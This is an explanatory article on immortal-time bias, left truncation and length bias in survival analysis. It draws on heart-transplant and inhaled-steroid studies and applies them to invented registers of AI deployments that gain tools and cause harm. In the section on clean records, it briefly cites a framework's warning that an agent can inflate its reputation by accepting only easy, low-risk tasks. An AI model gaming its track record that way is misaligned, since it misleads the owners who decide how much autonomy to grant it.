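# Immortal-time bias, left truncation and length bias in observational data on AI harm

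## Harm rates over time and three ways to miscount them

Immortal-time bias, left truncation and length bias are three timing errors that distort estimates of how soon, and how often, an event happens. They belong to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time between a starting point and an event. Researchers came to understand them mainly through studies of patients, but the same mathematics applies to AI systems. A system deployed by a bank or hospital has a starting date, and it may cause harm only weeks or months later, for example by leaking a customer's records or deleting a database. Most evidence on such delayed harm comes from logs, government registers and incident reports. The people who keep these records rarely set out to measure how risk changes with a system's age.

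### A register of six deployments

The invented register below lists six deployments. A *deployment* is one AI system used in one setting. The numbers are weeks of a single year, and the study ends at week 52. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that owners shut down a deployment as soon as it causes harm.

| Deployment | Launch | Monitoring starts | Tool access starts | Harm event | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
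| A | 0 | 0 | never | 8 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| C | 6 | 6 | never | none | 27 |
| D | 10 | 25 | 39 | none | still running |
| E | 12 | 12 | never | 16 | 16 |
| F | 22 | 32 | never | 40 | 40 |

The *harm event* is the outcome whose timing is in question. The tool could be anything that widens what the system can do, such as permission to send email unsupervised. Access to it is the *exposure*, the feature whose effect one wants to know. (Writers on AI incidents often use "exposure" for something else, the amount of use a system gets, such as miles driven.)

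The analyst has to choose *time zero*, the moment from which to count a deployment's time. Latour, Ramachandra and colleagues (2026), in *Timescales in Time-to-Event Analyses in Pregnancy*, define it as the point where researchers apply the eligibility criteria, assign treatment and begin follow-up. In the register, launch is the natural choice, which makes F 18 weeks old when it causes harm in week 40. But for D and F, follow-up began after launch, when D was 15 weeks old and F was 10.

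*Time at risk* is the time during which someone is watching a deployment and a harm event could enter the record, added up across deployments. A contributes 8 weeks, B 32, C 21, D 27, E 4 and F 8, for a total of 100. Four harm events in 100 weeks give a rate of 0.04 per deployment per week. The count of four is hard to interpret without the denominator. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that raw incident counts mix together how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how readily people notice and report harm.

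C and D had no harm event. C's owner retired it at 21 weeks of age, and D was still running when the study closed. Both are *right-censored*, meaning that observation stopped before any event. Dropping them would discard 48 weeks without harm and nearly double the rate, to 4/52. The usual methods instead count a censored unit for as long as it was observed. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that this requires units lost from view at a given age to be as likely to have the event later as the units that stay. The condition fails if C's owner retired it because it had begun to misbehave.

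Retirement also complicates the analysis because a retired system can no longer cause harm. Statisticians call such an exit a competing event, and it matters when estimating the share of units that will ever be affected. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) cites an analysis of stem-cell transplant patients in which treating death as ordinary censoring put the five-year probability of relapse at 0.515, when the correct figure was 0.316.

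### Hazard and survival

Using a single rate for the whole year assumes that risk stays the same as a deployment ages, an assumption that delayed harm puts in doubt. The *hazard*, written h(t), is the rate at which harm events occur at age t among deployments that have had none so far. The *risk set* at that age is the group of deployments that are under observation and still free of the event. At age 4 weeks, the risk set contains A, B, C and E. D and F also passed through that age, but they were not yet under observation. At 18 weeks, the risk set contains B, C, D and F.

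The *survival function* S(t) is the probability of reaching age t without a harm event. It follows from the hazard:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

With a constant hazard of 0.04 per week, the integral over 20 weeks is 0.8, and S(20) = exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45. If the hazard is instead 0.01 for the first ten weeks and 0.07 for the next ten, the integral is still 0.8, and 45 percent of deployments again reach week 20 without harm. At week 10, however, 90 percent are free of harm under the delayed hazard and 67 percent under the constant one. An investigator who stopped at week 10 would think the delayed hazard a quarter as dangerous as the constant one, and an investigator who started at week 10 would think it nearly twice as dangerous. A hazard can also fall over time. Among 825 women with ovarian cancer described by Clark and colleagues, the risk of death was high in the first year after diagnosis and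 fell afterwards.

A *Kaplan-Meier curve* estimates S(t) without assuming any shape for the hazard. At each age where a harm event occurs, it multiplies the survival estimate so far by the fraction of the risk set that had no event at that age. For the register, this gives 3/4 after E's harm event at 4 weeks, 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 after A's at 8 weeks, then 3/8 at 18 weeks and 3/16 at 32 weeks.

A *Cox model* compares groups by expressing the hazard as h₀(t) × exp(βx), where the baseline h₀(t) can take any shape and x is 1 for a deployment with the tool and 0 for one without. The model estimates the *hazard ratio*, exp(β), which is the hazard with the tool divided by the hazard without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

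In a lung cancer trial described by Clark and colleagues, 81 percent of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69 percent after radiotherapy with chemotherapy, a seemingly modest gain. A hazard ratio also takes into account how long each patient stayed well, which these percentages leave out. It was 0.58, meaning that among patients still free of relapse, the risk of relapse at any moment was 42 percent lower with chemotherapy.

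### Who is in the group, who was there, who gets picked

All of this depends on putting the right units in the risk set at the right ages, and analysts commonly get that wrong in three ways. *Immortal-time bias* arises when the analyst sorts units into groups by something that happened only later, and so credits a group with time in which its members could not have had the event. *Left truncation*, also called delayed entry, occurs when units come under observation some time after time zero, so those that had the event earlier never appear in the data. *Length bias* arises because units that last longer are more likely to be sampled.

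Deployments B and D received the tool partway through observation. A careless comparison of these two with the other four gives one harm event in 59 weeks against three in 41, a rate ratio of 0.23, which makes the tool look strongly protective. But B had no tool for its first 20 weeks, and if it had caused harm in week 12, it would have been counted as a deployment without the tool. Those 20 weeks are *immortal time*, as are the 14 weeks when D was under observation but did not yet have the tool. Counting these 34 weeks as time without the tool gives three events in 75 weeks without it and one in 25 weeks with it. Both rates are 0.04 per week, so the ratio is 1.

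The same error once made Academy Award winners appear to live almost four years longer than their less successful peers, because a performer has to live long enough to win. Alligon and colleagues recount that a reanalysis found no significant difference. Counting the weeks correctly may still not be enough. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, argue that the deeper problem is the difference between those who survive until the exposure and those who do not. If owners give the tool only to deployments that have behaved well for months, A and B are not comparable, even if their time is divided correctly.

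To illustrate left truncation, suppose F's owner also launched a seventh deployment, G, in week 12, and it caused harm in week 20. The owner started monitoring only in week 32, so G has no row, and you can't tell from the other six rows that it existed. Counting D and F from launch makes the problem worse, because it adds 25 weeks to the time at risk and lowers the rate from 0.04 to 4/125, or 0.032. A late entrant's time before monitoring is immortal time if it is counted, because a deployment that caused harm in that period would be missing from the register, like G.

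This is why Alligon and colleagues call left truncation "a specific type of immortal time bias". In their simulation, 42 percent of units had the event before observation began, and the true median time to the event was 25. The estimated median was 31.25 when they ignored late entry and 24.44 when they allowed for it. The distinction between the two names is still useful because an analyst who misgroups B and D keeps every harm event in the data but puts some weeks in the wrong column, whereas late entry removes harm events altogether. Correcting for late entry means including a unit in the risk set only from the age at which observation began.

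Length bias is closely related. In a randomly chosen week, a deployment that lasts 40 weeks is ten times as likely to be running as one that lasts four. An auditor who lists the deployments running in week 26 will find B, C, D and F but miss A and E, which both caused harm within eight weeks of launch and are no longer running. By the end of the year, the auditor's four deployments have lasted 28 weeks on average, compared with 21 for all six.

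Each deployment on the auditor's list came under observation at the age it had reached that day, which is another case of late entry. Akbari, Nakhaei Rad and Chen (2025) explain in *Pseudo-Observation Approach for Length-Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* that length-biased data are left-truncated data in which the time from onset to entry is uniformly distributed. Roughly, this requires new cases to start at a steady rate.

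### Why records of AI systems invite these errors

The US federal government keeps an annual inventory of the AI systems its agencies use, somewhat like the invented six-row register at full scale, under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has one date field, for the start of operation or of the pilot, so it records only the launch out of the register's five kinds of date. For high-impact systems, the form also has a multiple-choice question about whether a process for ongoing monitoring exists, but it doesn't record when monitoring began. An analyst using the inventory can therefore only count time from launch, which is wrong for any system whose monitoring began later.

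For some of these systems it probably did come later. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put risk practices in place for high-impact AI, including monitoring for adverse impacts, or terminate the system. The news site FedScoop found that a few agencies appeared to have missed the deadline. It also reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had changed the label of an AI-powered records system from high-impact to not high-impact, and that the Department of Energy had reclassified two systems already in use. Sorting systems by their current label would therefore group some of them by a decision made after launch, which introduces immortal-time bias.

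Retired systems can also disappear from the inventory, because agencies have to list them for just one more year. Anyone who downloads only the latest edition therefore gets something close to the auditor's week-26 list.

An agent's early log entries can be lost even when logging began on its first day. On Agentverse, a platform that hosts AI agents, developers can read only a rolling window of recent log entries, with no searchable history, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). Someone who investigates an agent after an incident may find that the entries from its first weeks are gone.

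Permissions change during use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Comparing people who have ever switched approval off with people who never have would repeat the mistake with B and D. Anthropic plausibly attributes the rise to gradually growing trust. But only people who keep using the product reach 750 sessions, so if cautious or disappointed users quit sooner, some of the rise would come from their leaving.

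Audits tend to start from what is available today. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents that met its criteria on December 31, 2025, one of which was that the public could use the product. That criterion is sensible for a study of what developers disclose, but a sample chosen this way to estimate harm rates would leave out every agent that its developer had withdrawn before that date. The textbook correction for length bias would not be safe to apply either, because it assumes that launches come at a steady pace, and 24 of the 30 agents first appeared, or received major agentic features, in 2024 or 2025.

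Length bias can arise even when calendar time plays no part in the sampling. For another part of its study, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API, the interface through which other companies build on its models. A deployment that makes a thousand calls has a thousand chances of entering such a sample, compared with three for a deployment that finishes its work in three calls. Anthropic notes that its sample therefore overrepresents deployments with long runs of calls, such as software engineering with repeated file edits.

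## Heart transplants and inhaled steroids: how immortal time was found in medicine

Surgeons began transplanting human hearts in the late 1960s, and within a few years doctors were arguing over whether the operation prolonged life. Patients accepted for a transplant waited on a list until a donor heart became available. In early studies, candidates who received a heart appeared to live far longer than those who never did, but the studies counted the time recipients had survived on the list toward their survival.

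In 1972 the statistician Mitchell Gail objected that this comparison favored the operation, because a candidate had to survive until a donor was found to count as a recipient. According to *Statistical Methods for Accommodating Immortal Time* (Wang, Peduzzi and colleagues, 2022), candidates went without a transplant mainly because they died before a heart arrived. Those who died early were therefore almost automatically counted in the comparison group, and recipients would have outlived the others even if the surgery had done nothing. Gail called the wait a "grace period" or "waiting period"; the term "immortal time" came later.

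Wang and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 103 transplant candidates at Stanford, 69 of whom received a heart. Grouping the patients by whether they ever had a transplant gives a hazard ratio for death of 0.19, an apparent reduction of about four-fifths. Counting the wait before surgery as time without a transplant gives a ratio of 0.92, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.51 to 1.66. That interval is consistent with a large benefit or a large harm, so the data can't settle whether the surgery helped. But most of the apparent benefit in the first analysis came from how it grouped the patients.

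*Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection* (Yates, Parks and Dodd, 2025) traces recognition of the problem to William Farr in 1843, before Gail. Despite earlier warnings, researchers made the same error again in drug studies around 2000.

### Ninety days after discharge

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lung disease that includes emphysema and chronic bronchitis. Inhaled corticosteroids work well against asthma, and in the 1980s doctors began giving them to COPD patients before anyone had run a randomized trial. Sin and Tu (2001), in *Inhaled corticosteroids and the risk of mortality and readmission in elderly patients*, looked for a benefit in Ontario's health insurance records. They followed 22,620 people over 65 for up to a year after discharge from a hospital stay for COPD. The 11,481 who filled at least one steroid prescription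 within 90 days of discharge counted as users, and the other 11,139 as non-users. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the hazard of death was 29 percent lower among users than among non-users (hazard ratio 0.71).

The immortal days are those between discharge and the first filled prescription. A patient who went home on March 1 and first filled a prescription on April 10 contributed 40 days of "steroid use" before taking any steroid, and could not have died during those days and still been counted as a user. A patient who died on March 20 before filling a prescription was counted as a non-user.

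*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) estimated how much this mattered, using rounded figures from the Ontario study: 12,000 patients and 9,000 person-years in each group, with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users. The Ontario study did not report when patients filled their first prescription, so Suissa assumed an average of 45 days, halfway through the window, which gives 1,500 immortal person-years. The table shows the rate ratio when an analyst counts this time as steroid use, drops it, or counts it as non-use.

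| The 1,500 immortal person-years | Users: deaths / person-years | Non-users: deaths / person-years | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as steroid use | 1,000 / 9,000 | 1,400 / 9,000 | 0.71 |
| Dropped | 1,000 / 7,500 | 1,400 / 9,000 | 0.86 |
| Counted as non-use | 1,000 / 7,500 | 1,400 / 10,500 | 1.00 |

The corrected ratio of exactly 1.00 depends partly on the assumed 45 days. If patients filled their prescriptions after 20 days on average, which seems possible for people just out of hospital, the ratio would be 0.83 and some of the benefit would remain.

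Suissa had better evidence from a second set of patients, because he knew their prescription dates. Among 979 people discharged after a COPD admission in Saskatchewan, the Ontario method gave a hazard ratio of 0.69 for death or readmission. When each patient counted as a user only from the first prescription, the ratio was 1.00 (0.79 to 1.26). A randomized trial called TORCH later tested the drugs directly in 6,112 patients followed for three years. An analysis that separated the effect of the steroid from that of the bronchodilator many patients took with it found no effect of the steroid on deaths, with a rate ratio of 1.00 (0.89 to 1.13).

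Suissa also showed that the Ontario method could make almost any drug look beneficial. In the records of 3,315 patients, two classes of drug not known to help heart disease appeared to reduce deaths, with rate ratios of 0.73 and 0.78. When Suissa assigned the time correctly, the ratios were 0.98 and 0.94.

### How large the bias gets

Simple algebra gives the size of the error. Let T₁ be the time people truly spent exposed, I the immortal time before their exposure began, and T₀ the time contributed by people who were never exposed. Let d₁ be the number of deaths during exposure and d₀ the number without it. The correct rate ratio treats immortal time as unexposed:

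RR(correct) = (d₁ / T₁) ÷ (d₀ / (T₀ + I))

The naive analysis adds I to the exposed group instead:

RR(naive) = (d₁ / (T₁ + I)) ÷ (d₀ / T₀)

Dividing one by the other cancels the deaths and leaves

RR(naive) = RR(correct) × T₁/(T₁ + I) × T₀/(T₀ + I)

The fraction T₁/(T₁ + I) is the effect of adding immortal time to the exposed group, which lowers its death rate. The fraction T₀/(T₀ + I) is the effect of leaving that time out of the comparison group, which raises its rate. Both fractions are below 1 whenever there is any immortal time, so the error always makes the exposure look safer than the correct ratio does. With Suissa's rounded Ontario figures, the product is 7,500/9,000 × 9,000/10,500, or 0.71. For the tool in the invented register of six deployments, it is 25/59 × 41/75, or 0.23.

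A drug that raised the death rate by 40 percent would therefore have looked harmless in the Ontario analysis. Something similar seems to have happened with statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. Catalog of Bias' *Immortal time bias* describes a cohort study in which statins appeared to slow the progression of diabetes, with a hazard ratio of 0.74. Assigning the follow-up time correctly raised the ratio to 1.97.

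Some analysts notice the problem and drop the immortal time. This stops it from inflating the exposed group's follow-up, but the time is still missing from the comparison group, so the naive ratio equals the correct one times T₀/(T₀ + I). *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* describes this as the less well-known form of the bias, though probably a common one. It can be severe when most people are eventually exposed, because T₀ is then small. In the Stanford data, dropping the waiting time only moves the hazard ratio from 0.19 to 0.25.

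A British study of inhaled steroids made this mistake, although its title described its designs as free of immortal time bias. It compared 1,091 patients who received a steroid prescription on the day they left hospital with 538 who received none all year, and reported a hazard ratio of 0.69 for readmission or death. Suissa points out that 2,769 other patients had no prescription at discharge but received one later. They belonged in the comparison group, and leaving them out discarded the time they spent alive, out of hospital and without steroids. Including them raised the hazard ratio to 1.48. That figure is weak evidence that steroids do harm, since doctors may have given prescriptions at discharge to the sicker patients.

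The formula implies that the bias grows with I, and Suissa's *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) found that it increases in proportion to the duration of immortal time. The same paper showed that the bias is worse when the hazard falls with age. More of the deaths then come before anyone can start the drug, and those deaths are all counted in the comparison group. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients die within a year, and half of those still alive at two months start a useless drug. If 40 of the deaths come in the first two months, 80 of the 480 users die (17 percent) and 120 of the 520 others (23 percent), a ratio of 0.72. If 120 of the deaths come in the first two months, 40 of 440 users die against 160 of 560 others, and the ratio falls to 0.32.

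Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a harmful treatment with a true hazard ratio of 1.65. Half the patients could start the treatment at random times. Sorting patients into ever-treated and never-treated gave a hazard ratio of about 0.59 when the underlying hazard was constant, 0.40 when it fell over time and 0.86 when it rose. Making the constant hazard ten times higher hardly changed the result (0.62), so how the hazard changes over time seems to matter more than its level.

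The error was mildest when the hazard rose over time, as it does when harm takes time to appear. Even then, a treatment that raised the hazard by 65 percent appeared to lower it by 14 percent. Dropping the immortal time in that case overstated the harm, giving a hazard ratio of about 2.19 instead of 1.65. Analysts who drop it usually restart a treated patient's clock at the start of treatment. The model then compares treated people who have been in the study for months with untreated people who have just entered, so the extra risk that comes with age looks like an effect of the treatment. The algebra above does not capture this because it uses crude rates, which ignore age.

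### Two corrections and their costs

Mantel and Byar worked out one standard correction in 1974, using heart-transplant data. It treats exposure as *time-varying*, so a patient counts as unexposed until treatment starts and as exposed afterwards. If a patient leaves hospital on day 0, fills a first prescription on day 30 and dies on day 200, the analyst splits the record into two rows. The "unexposed" row covers days 0 to 30 and ends without a death, and the "exposed" row covers days 30 to 200 and ends with the death. A patient who never fills a prescription keeps a single unexposed row. For each death, a Cox model compares the person who died with everyone else in the risk set, using each person's exposure on that day. The patient in the example counts as unexposed when someone else dies on day 12 and as exposed when someone dies on day 60.

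In simulations by Wang and colleagues, this method recovered the true hazard ratio almost exactly, whatever the shape of the hazard. The simulations favored the method, though, because the simulated patients started treatment at random, which real patients seldom do. The method also needs a date for every start of exposure and every event, which many datasets lack. The simple version assumes that exposure never stops once it has begun.

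*Landmark analysis*, which Anderson, Cain and Gelber proposed in 1983 for cancer studies, needs less detail. The analyst picks a fixed day, say day 90 after discharge, preferably before seeing any results, and excludes everyone who died or left the study before then. The analyst sorts the remaining patients by whether they had started the drug by day 90 and counts time and deaths only from that day on. Both groups have survived equally long before counting begins. Anyone who starts the drug later stays in the unexposed group.

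The main drawback of a landmark analysis is that it discards data. Wang and colleagues cite a study of implanted defibrillators in dialysis patients after cardiac arrest, in which only 26 percent of 30,230 patients were still alive at the 30-day landmark. Its result applies to the survivors, who may not resemble the patients doctors have to make decisions about on day 1. If the exposure causes harm quickly, a landmark analysis can miss most of that harm. People first exposed after the landmark also blur the comparison between the groups, which may partly explain why the landmark estimates in the simulations were between 1.39 and 1.57, below the true value of 1.65.

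The choice of day matters too, as the Stanford data show.

| Method | Hazard ratio for death after transplant | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ever against never | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Waiting time dropped | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.42 |
| Time-varying exposure | 0.92 | 0.51 to 1.66 |
| Landmark at day 20 | 1.36 | 0.77 to 2.42 |
| Landmark at day 40 | 0.91 | 0.50 to 1.65 |
| Landmark at day 60 | 0.62 | 0.30 to 1.28 |

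An analyst who could choose among the landmarks after seeing the results could report that transplants raise the death rate by a third or cut it by more than a third. The intervals are so wide that the three results don't contradict one another, but a reader shown only one of them would not know that. In an influenza study that Yates and colleagues reviewed, a landmark analysis gave 0.39, which was further from the time-varying result of 0.87 than the naive analysis's 0.52. They attributed this to the imprecision caused by discarding data.

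When the data record the date each patient started treatment, a time-varying exposure is usually the better choice, and landmark analysis is a fallback. More elaborate methods include cloning each patient's record and reweighting the copies.

### Misclassified time or different people

Suissa describes the error as misclassified time, in which some days are counted in the wrong exposure group and reclassifying them corrects the result. This account fits the evidence on inhaled steroids well, since reclassifying the days in the Saskatchewan data gave a rate ratio of 1.00, which was consistent with the randomized trial.

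It does less well with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that hospitals gave to COVID-19 patients. Yates and colleagues built a tool that estimates how protective a treatment with no effect would look from miscounted time alone, given how soon patients start treatment and how soon they die. For one large hydroxychloroquine study, the tool gave a rate ratio of 0.49. The study's naive analysis had found 1.04, and randomized trials later found no benefit and perhaps slight harm. Yates and colleagues suspect that a second bias had canceled the first, most likely because doctors gave the drug to sicker patients. If so, correcting only the miscounted time would have made the drug look much more dangerous than it was.

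Yang and colleagues argue against the miscounting account with causal diagrams of an imagined study of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. The study counts time from the publication of the discovery. Scientists who survive the years after publication are more likely to win and more likely to be alive later. Survival up to the award is therefore a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, which makes it a confounder. Counting the winners' time from the award instead removes the immortal time but not this confounding.

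Their diagrams also show a separate problem, selection, which arises when researchers include only people who survived for some time after exposure. Suppose a study includes only scientists who reached 75, and the prize really does prolong life. Some frail winners will have reached 75 because of the prize, while equally frail non-winners died earlier and are missing from the sample. The winners in the sample are therefore frailer than the non-winners, and the prize looks less beneficial than it is. A harmful exposure would likewise look less harmful than it is. Yang and colleagues argue that landmark analysis reduces confounding but introduces this kind of selection.

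*A structural description of biases that generate immortal time* (2024) keeps the word "misclassification" but applies it to patients, whom the analyst assigns to a treatment plan using information from after follow-up began. On this view, immortal time results from wrong assignment or wrong selection. The remedy is to describe the randomized trial one would have liked to run and copy its timing, so that eligibility, assignment and follow-up all start together. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* gives an example from ovarian cancer, in which a naive analysis of a chemotherapy gave a hazard ratio of 0.56. A design that copied an actual trial gave 1.12, which was compatible with the trial's result.

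This dispute is partly about words. In a time-varying analysis, everyone in a risk set has survived to the same age, so survival up to that point can no longer favor one group. But people who have started treatment may still be healthier or sicker than those who haven't, and Yang and colleagues say the analyst has to adjust for the changing factors that affect both the start of treatment and the outcome.

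In *Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics*, Xu and Mansmann (2026) study donor stem-cell transplants for acute myeloid leukemia, where the risk of death often jumps just after the transplant and then declines. Time since transplant can therefore predict death better than time since diagnosis, but the usual time-varying Cox model uses a single time scale and assumes one baseline hazard for everybody. Xu and Mansmann show that such models can be systematically biased even when every day is correctly classified as before or after the transplant.

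Xu and Mansmann also doubt that the resulting hazard ratio helps a patient choose a treatment. Someone newly in remission has to choose between planning a transplant in a few months and having chemotherapy alone, without knowing whether the disease will return before the transplant. They therefore compare the risk of dying within three years under each plan, and patients who relapse or die while waiting still count toward the transplant plan.

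## AI agents grouped by whether they ever received a tool

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions of its own, such as running code or sending messages. Owners often wait until some time after launch to decide whether to give an agent another tool, such as a payment system. Comparing agents that ever had the tool with agents that never did therefore introduces immortal-time bias, as in the early heart-transplant studies.

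The size of the error is easiest to see in a constructed example, where the tool's true effect is known. Suppose owners launch 1,000 deployments, each with a constant hazard of 0.10 harm events a month. Observation of each deployment ends at its first harm event or at month 12, whichever comes first. At month 3, the owners randomly pick half of the deployments that are still free of harm and give them a tool that has no effect on the hazard.

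By month 3, 1,000 × (1 − e^(−0.3)) ≈ 259 deployments have caused harm and 741 have not. About 370 of the 741 receive the tool and 370 do not. Over the next nine months, in each group, 370 × (1 − e^(−0.9)) ≈ 220 deployments cause harm during 2,198 months of observation. The recipients also spent 370 × 3 ≈ 1,111 months waiting for the tool. The table shows how the rate ratio changes with the way an analyst counts these immortal months. The last column repeats the calculation for a tool that doubles the hazard.

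| The 1,111 months before the tool | With tool: harm events / months | Without tool: harm events / months | Rate ratio | Rate ratio if the tool doubles the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as time with the tool | 220 / 3,309 | 479 / 3,679 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Dropped | 220 / 2,198 | 479 / 3,679 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| Counted as time without the tool | 220 / 2,198 | 479 / 4,790 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Grouping deployments by whether they ever had the tool gives harm rates of 0.066 a month for those that did and 0.130 for those that did not. A tool with no effect therefore appears to halve the risk, because all 259 early harm events are counted in the group without it. If the tool doubles the hazard, its recipients cause 309 harm events in 1,546 months of use. Adding the months they spent waiting for the tool lowers their rate to 309/2,657, or 0.116, so the tool still looks slightly protective. This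 comparison would show harm only if the tool multiplied the hazard by more than 2.3.

Grouping agents by how much they used a tool causes the same problem, because an agent shut down in week two never had time to make many calls. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020) describes a claim that cancer patients who received a higher total dose of a drug stayed disease-free longer. Immortal-time bias explained the whole effect, since patients who died early could not have accumulated high doses. The paper's rule is that an exposure at time t may depend only on what happened before t.

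Grouping agents by how long they used a tool fails too. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (Voinot, Simon-Tillaux and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average survival of people observed to take a drug for d months is the average among those who survived past d. With a constant hazard of 0.10 per month and no end to follow-up, deployments run for ten months on average before causing harm, but those that kept a useless tool for their first six months average sixteen.

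Some studies also require a minimum amount of use. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) includes only GitHub users with at least five code commits made jointly with Claude, and states that its results therefore describe sustained adopters. That rule is reasonable for studying how adopters' work changes, but a study of harm that used it would miss anyone who gave up after the agent broke something in the second commit.

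### When harm itself puts an agent in the group

The error can also make a group look more dangerous than it is. This happens when a harm event brings deployments into the group, instead of keeping them out as it did with the tool group in the example.

Revoking a tool can bias the comparison in either direction. *Causal Effects of Early Discontinuation of Proton Pump Inhibitors on Kidney Failure* notes that patients who stop a drug must have been free of the event until then. Agents whose owners withdraw a tool during a routine permissions review would look safe for the same reason. But owners also withdraw tools because something went wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposed framework for handing tasks to agents, recommends that failures in irreversible, high-stakes tasks trigger immediate termination or referral to a human. Where owners follow that advice, the agents recorded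 as referred to a human will largely be ones that have already failed.

Of the same 1,000 deployments without the tool, 699 have caused harm by month 12. Suppose half of their owners respond by requiring human approval for future actions, and nobody else does. The deployments that ever had the approval step then show 349 harm events in 1,687 months, against 349 in 5,301 months for the rest, a rate ratio of 3.1. But all 1,687 of those months came before the approval step was added and should count as time without it, so the data contain no evidence about whether it works.

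In practice, some owners would add the step as a precaution and others in response to harm. Suppose a random half of the deployments still harm-free at month 3 get a useless approval step then, and some of the others get it after causing harm. The naive ratio is 0.80 if a quarter of the others that cause harm get the step, and 1.24 if half do. An analyst who doesn't know why each owner added the step can't tell whether the ratio is too low or too high.

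### When harm leaves the agent running

Many harms don't end a deployment. A customer-service agent that wrongly refunds an order will probably be answering customers the next day, and may make the same mistake again. If harm neither stops an agent nor affects its access to the tool, the time before access isn't immortal. *Implications of immortal person-time when outcomes are nonfatal* (Liang, Seeger and Dore, 2016) examines the effects of mishandling that time in this case, assuming constant event rates.

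The naive analysis counts the waiting time, and any harm events during it, in the tool group, so the error depends on the harm rate during the wait. If that rate was lower than both the rate after the tool arrived and the rate among agents that never got it, the naive ratio is too low. If it was higher than both, the ratio is too high, and if all three rates are equal, there is no error. Liang and colleagues describe the first two cases as bias toward and away from a ratio of 1, which is correct for an exposure that raises the rate. If the analyst drops the waiting time instead, the error depends only on how the rate during the wait compares with the rate among agents that never got the tool.

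Suppose all 1,000 deployments run for the full year at 0.10 harm events a month, and a random half of them get the useless tool at month 3. Each half has 600 harm events in 6,000 months, so the naive ratio is correctly 1.00. If the tool instead doubles the rate, its recipients have 150 harm events before they get it and 900 afterwards, and the naive ratio is 1.75 instead of 2.00. This error is much smaller than turning 2.00 into 0.89.

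The bias is milder only if owners ignore past harm when deciding whether to add the tool. If they require three months without harm first, about 370 deployments get the tool, and all 300 harm events from the first three months belong to deployments that don't. The naive ratio for a tool that has no effect is then 0.65, even though no deployment ever stops. The analyst can also cause this problem by ending each agent's record at its first harm event. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (Tankpinou Zoumenou, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) notes that immortal-time bias can arise with any nonfatal outcome if researchers define treatment only by what a patient received before the outcome.

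When an agent can cause harm more than once, a constant incident rate is a doubtful assumption, because owners tend to fix or restrict an agent after its first incident. Several incidents from one faulty agent also carry less information than the same number from separate agents, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

### Access goes to agents with clean records

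So far the owners have chosen at random, but real owners have little reason to do so. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 57.0 percent said they were more likely to grant an agent permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends a similar policy, in which an agent's autonomy depends on a reputation built from its past actions.

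Suppose 500 deployments are reliable, with a hazard of 0.05 a month, and 500 are error-prone, with a hazard of 0.15. Owners can't observe the hazard, but minor warnings in the logs let them guess. At month 3 they give the useless tool to 80 percent of the reliable deployments that are still free of harm and to 20 percent of the error-prone ones. Grouping by "ever had the tool" gives a rate ratio of 0.30. Counting each month according to whether the deployment had the tool at that time gives 172 harm events in 2,810 months with the tool and 471 in 4,484 months without it, a ratio of 0.58. The tool still seems to prevent a large share of the harm, even with the timing corrected, because most of the deployments that received it were reliable. The ratio is 1.00 only when these months are compared separately within the reliable and the error-prone deployments.

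A real analyst would have the warnings but not the labels "reliable" and "error-prone". Matching agents on their records helps only as far as those records reflect how the agents would behave with the tool. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, so the comparison must also account for the difficulty of past work.

Differences between people who get a tool and people who don't can also make the tool look worse than it is. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied which Microsoft engineers started using Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests (proposed code changes) a week had 34 percent higher odds of trying it than those who had created none. Busy engineers give an agent more chances to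 break something, so incidents per engineer would probably be higher among adopters even if the agent added no risk.

### "Grant at month 3 or never" as a trial

A randomized trial would solve both problems, since chance would decide which agents got the tool and follow-up would start at the same point for all of them. *Target-trial emulation*, the remedy already described for medical studies, copies the design of such a trial using existing records. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* cites a review of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75 percent had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

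In the constructed example, the simplest trial starts at month 3. A deployment is eligible if it is still running, has caused no harm and has never had the tool. Its group depends on whether the owner grants the tool that day. Each group has 370 deployments and 220 later harm events, so the ratio is 1.00. Because every grant happens on the same day, this is also a landmark analysis.

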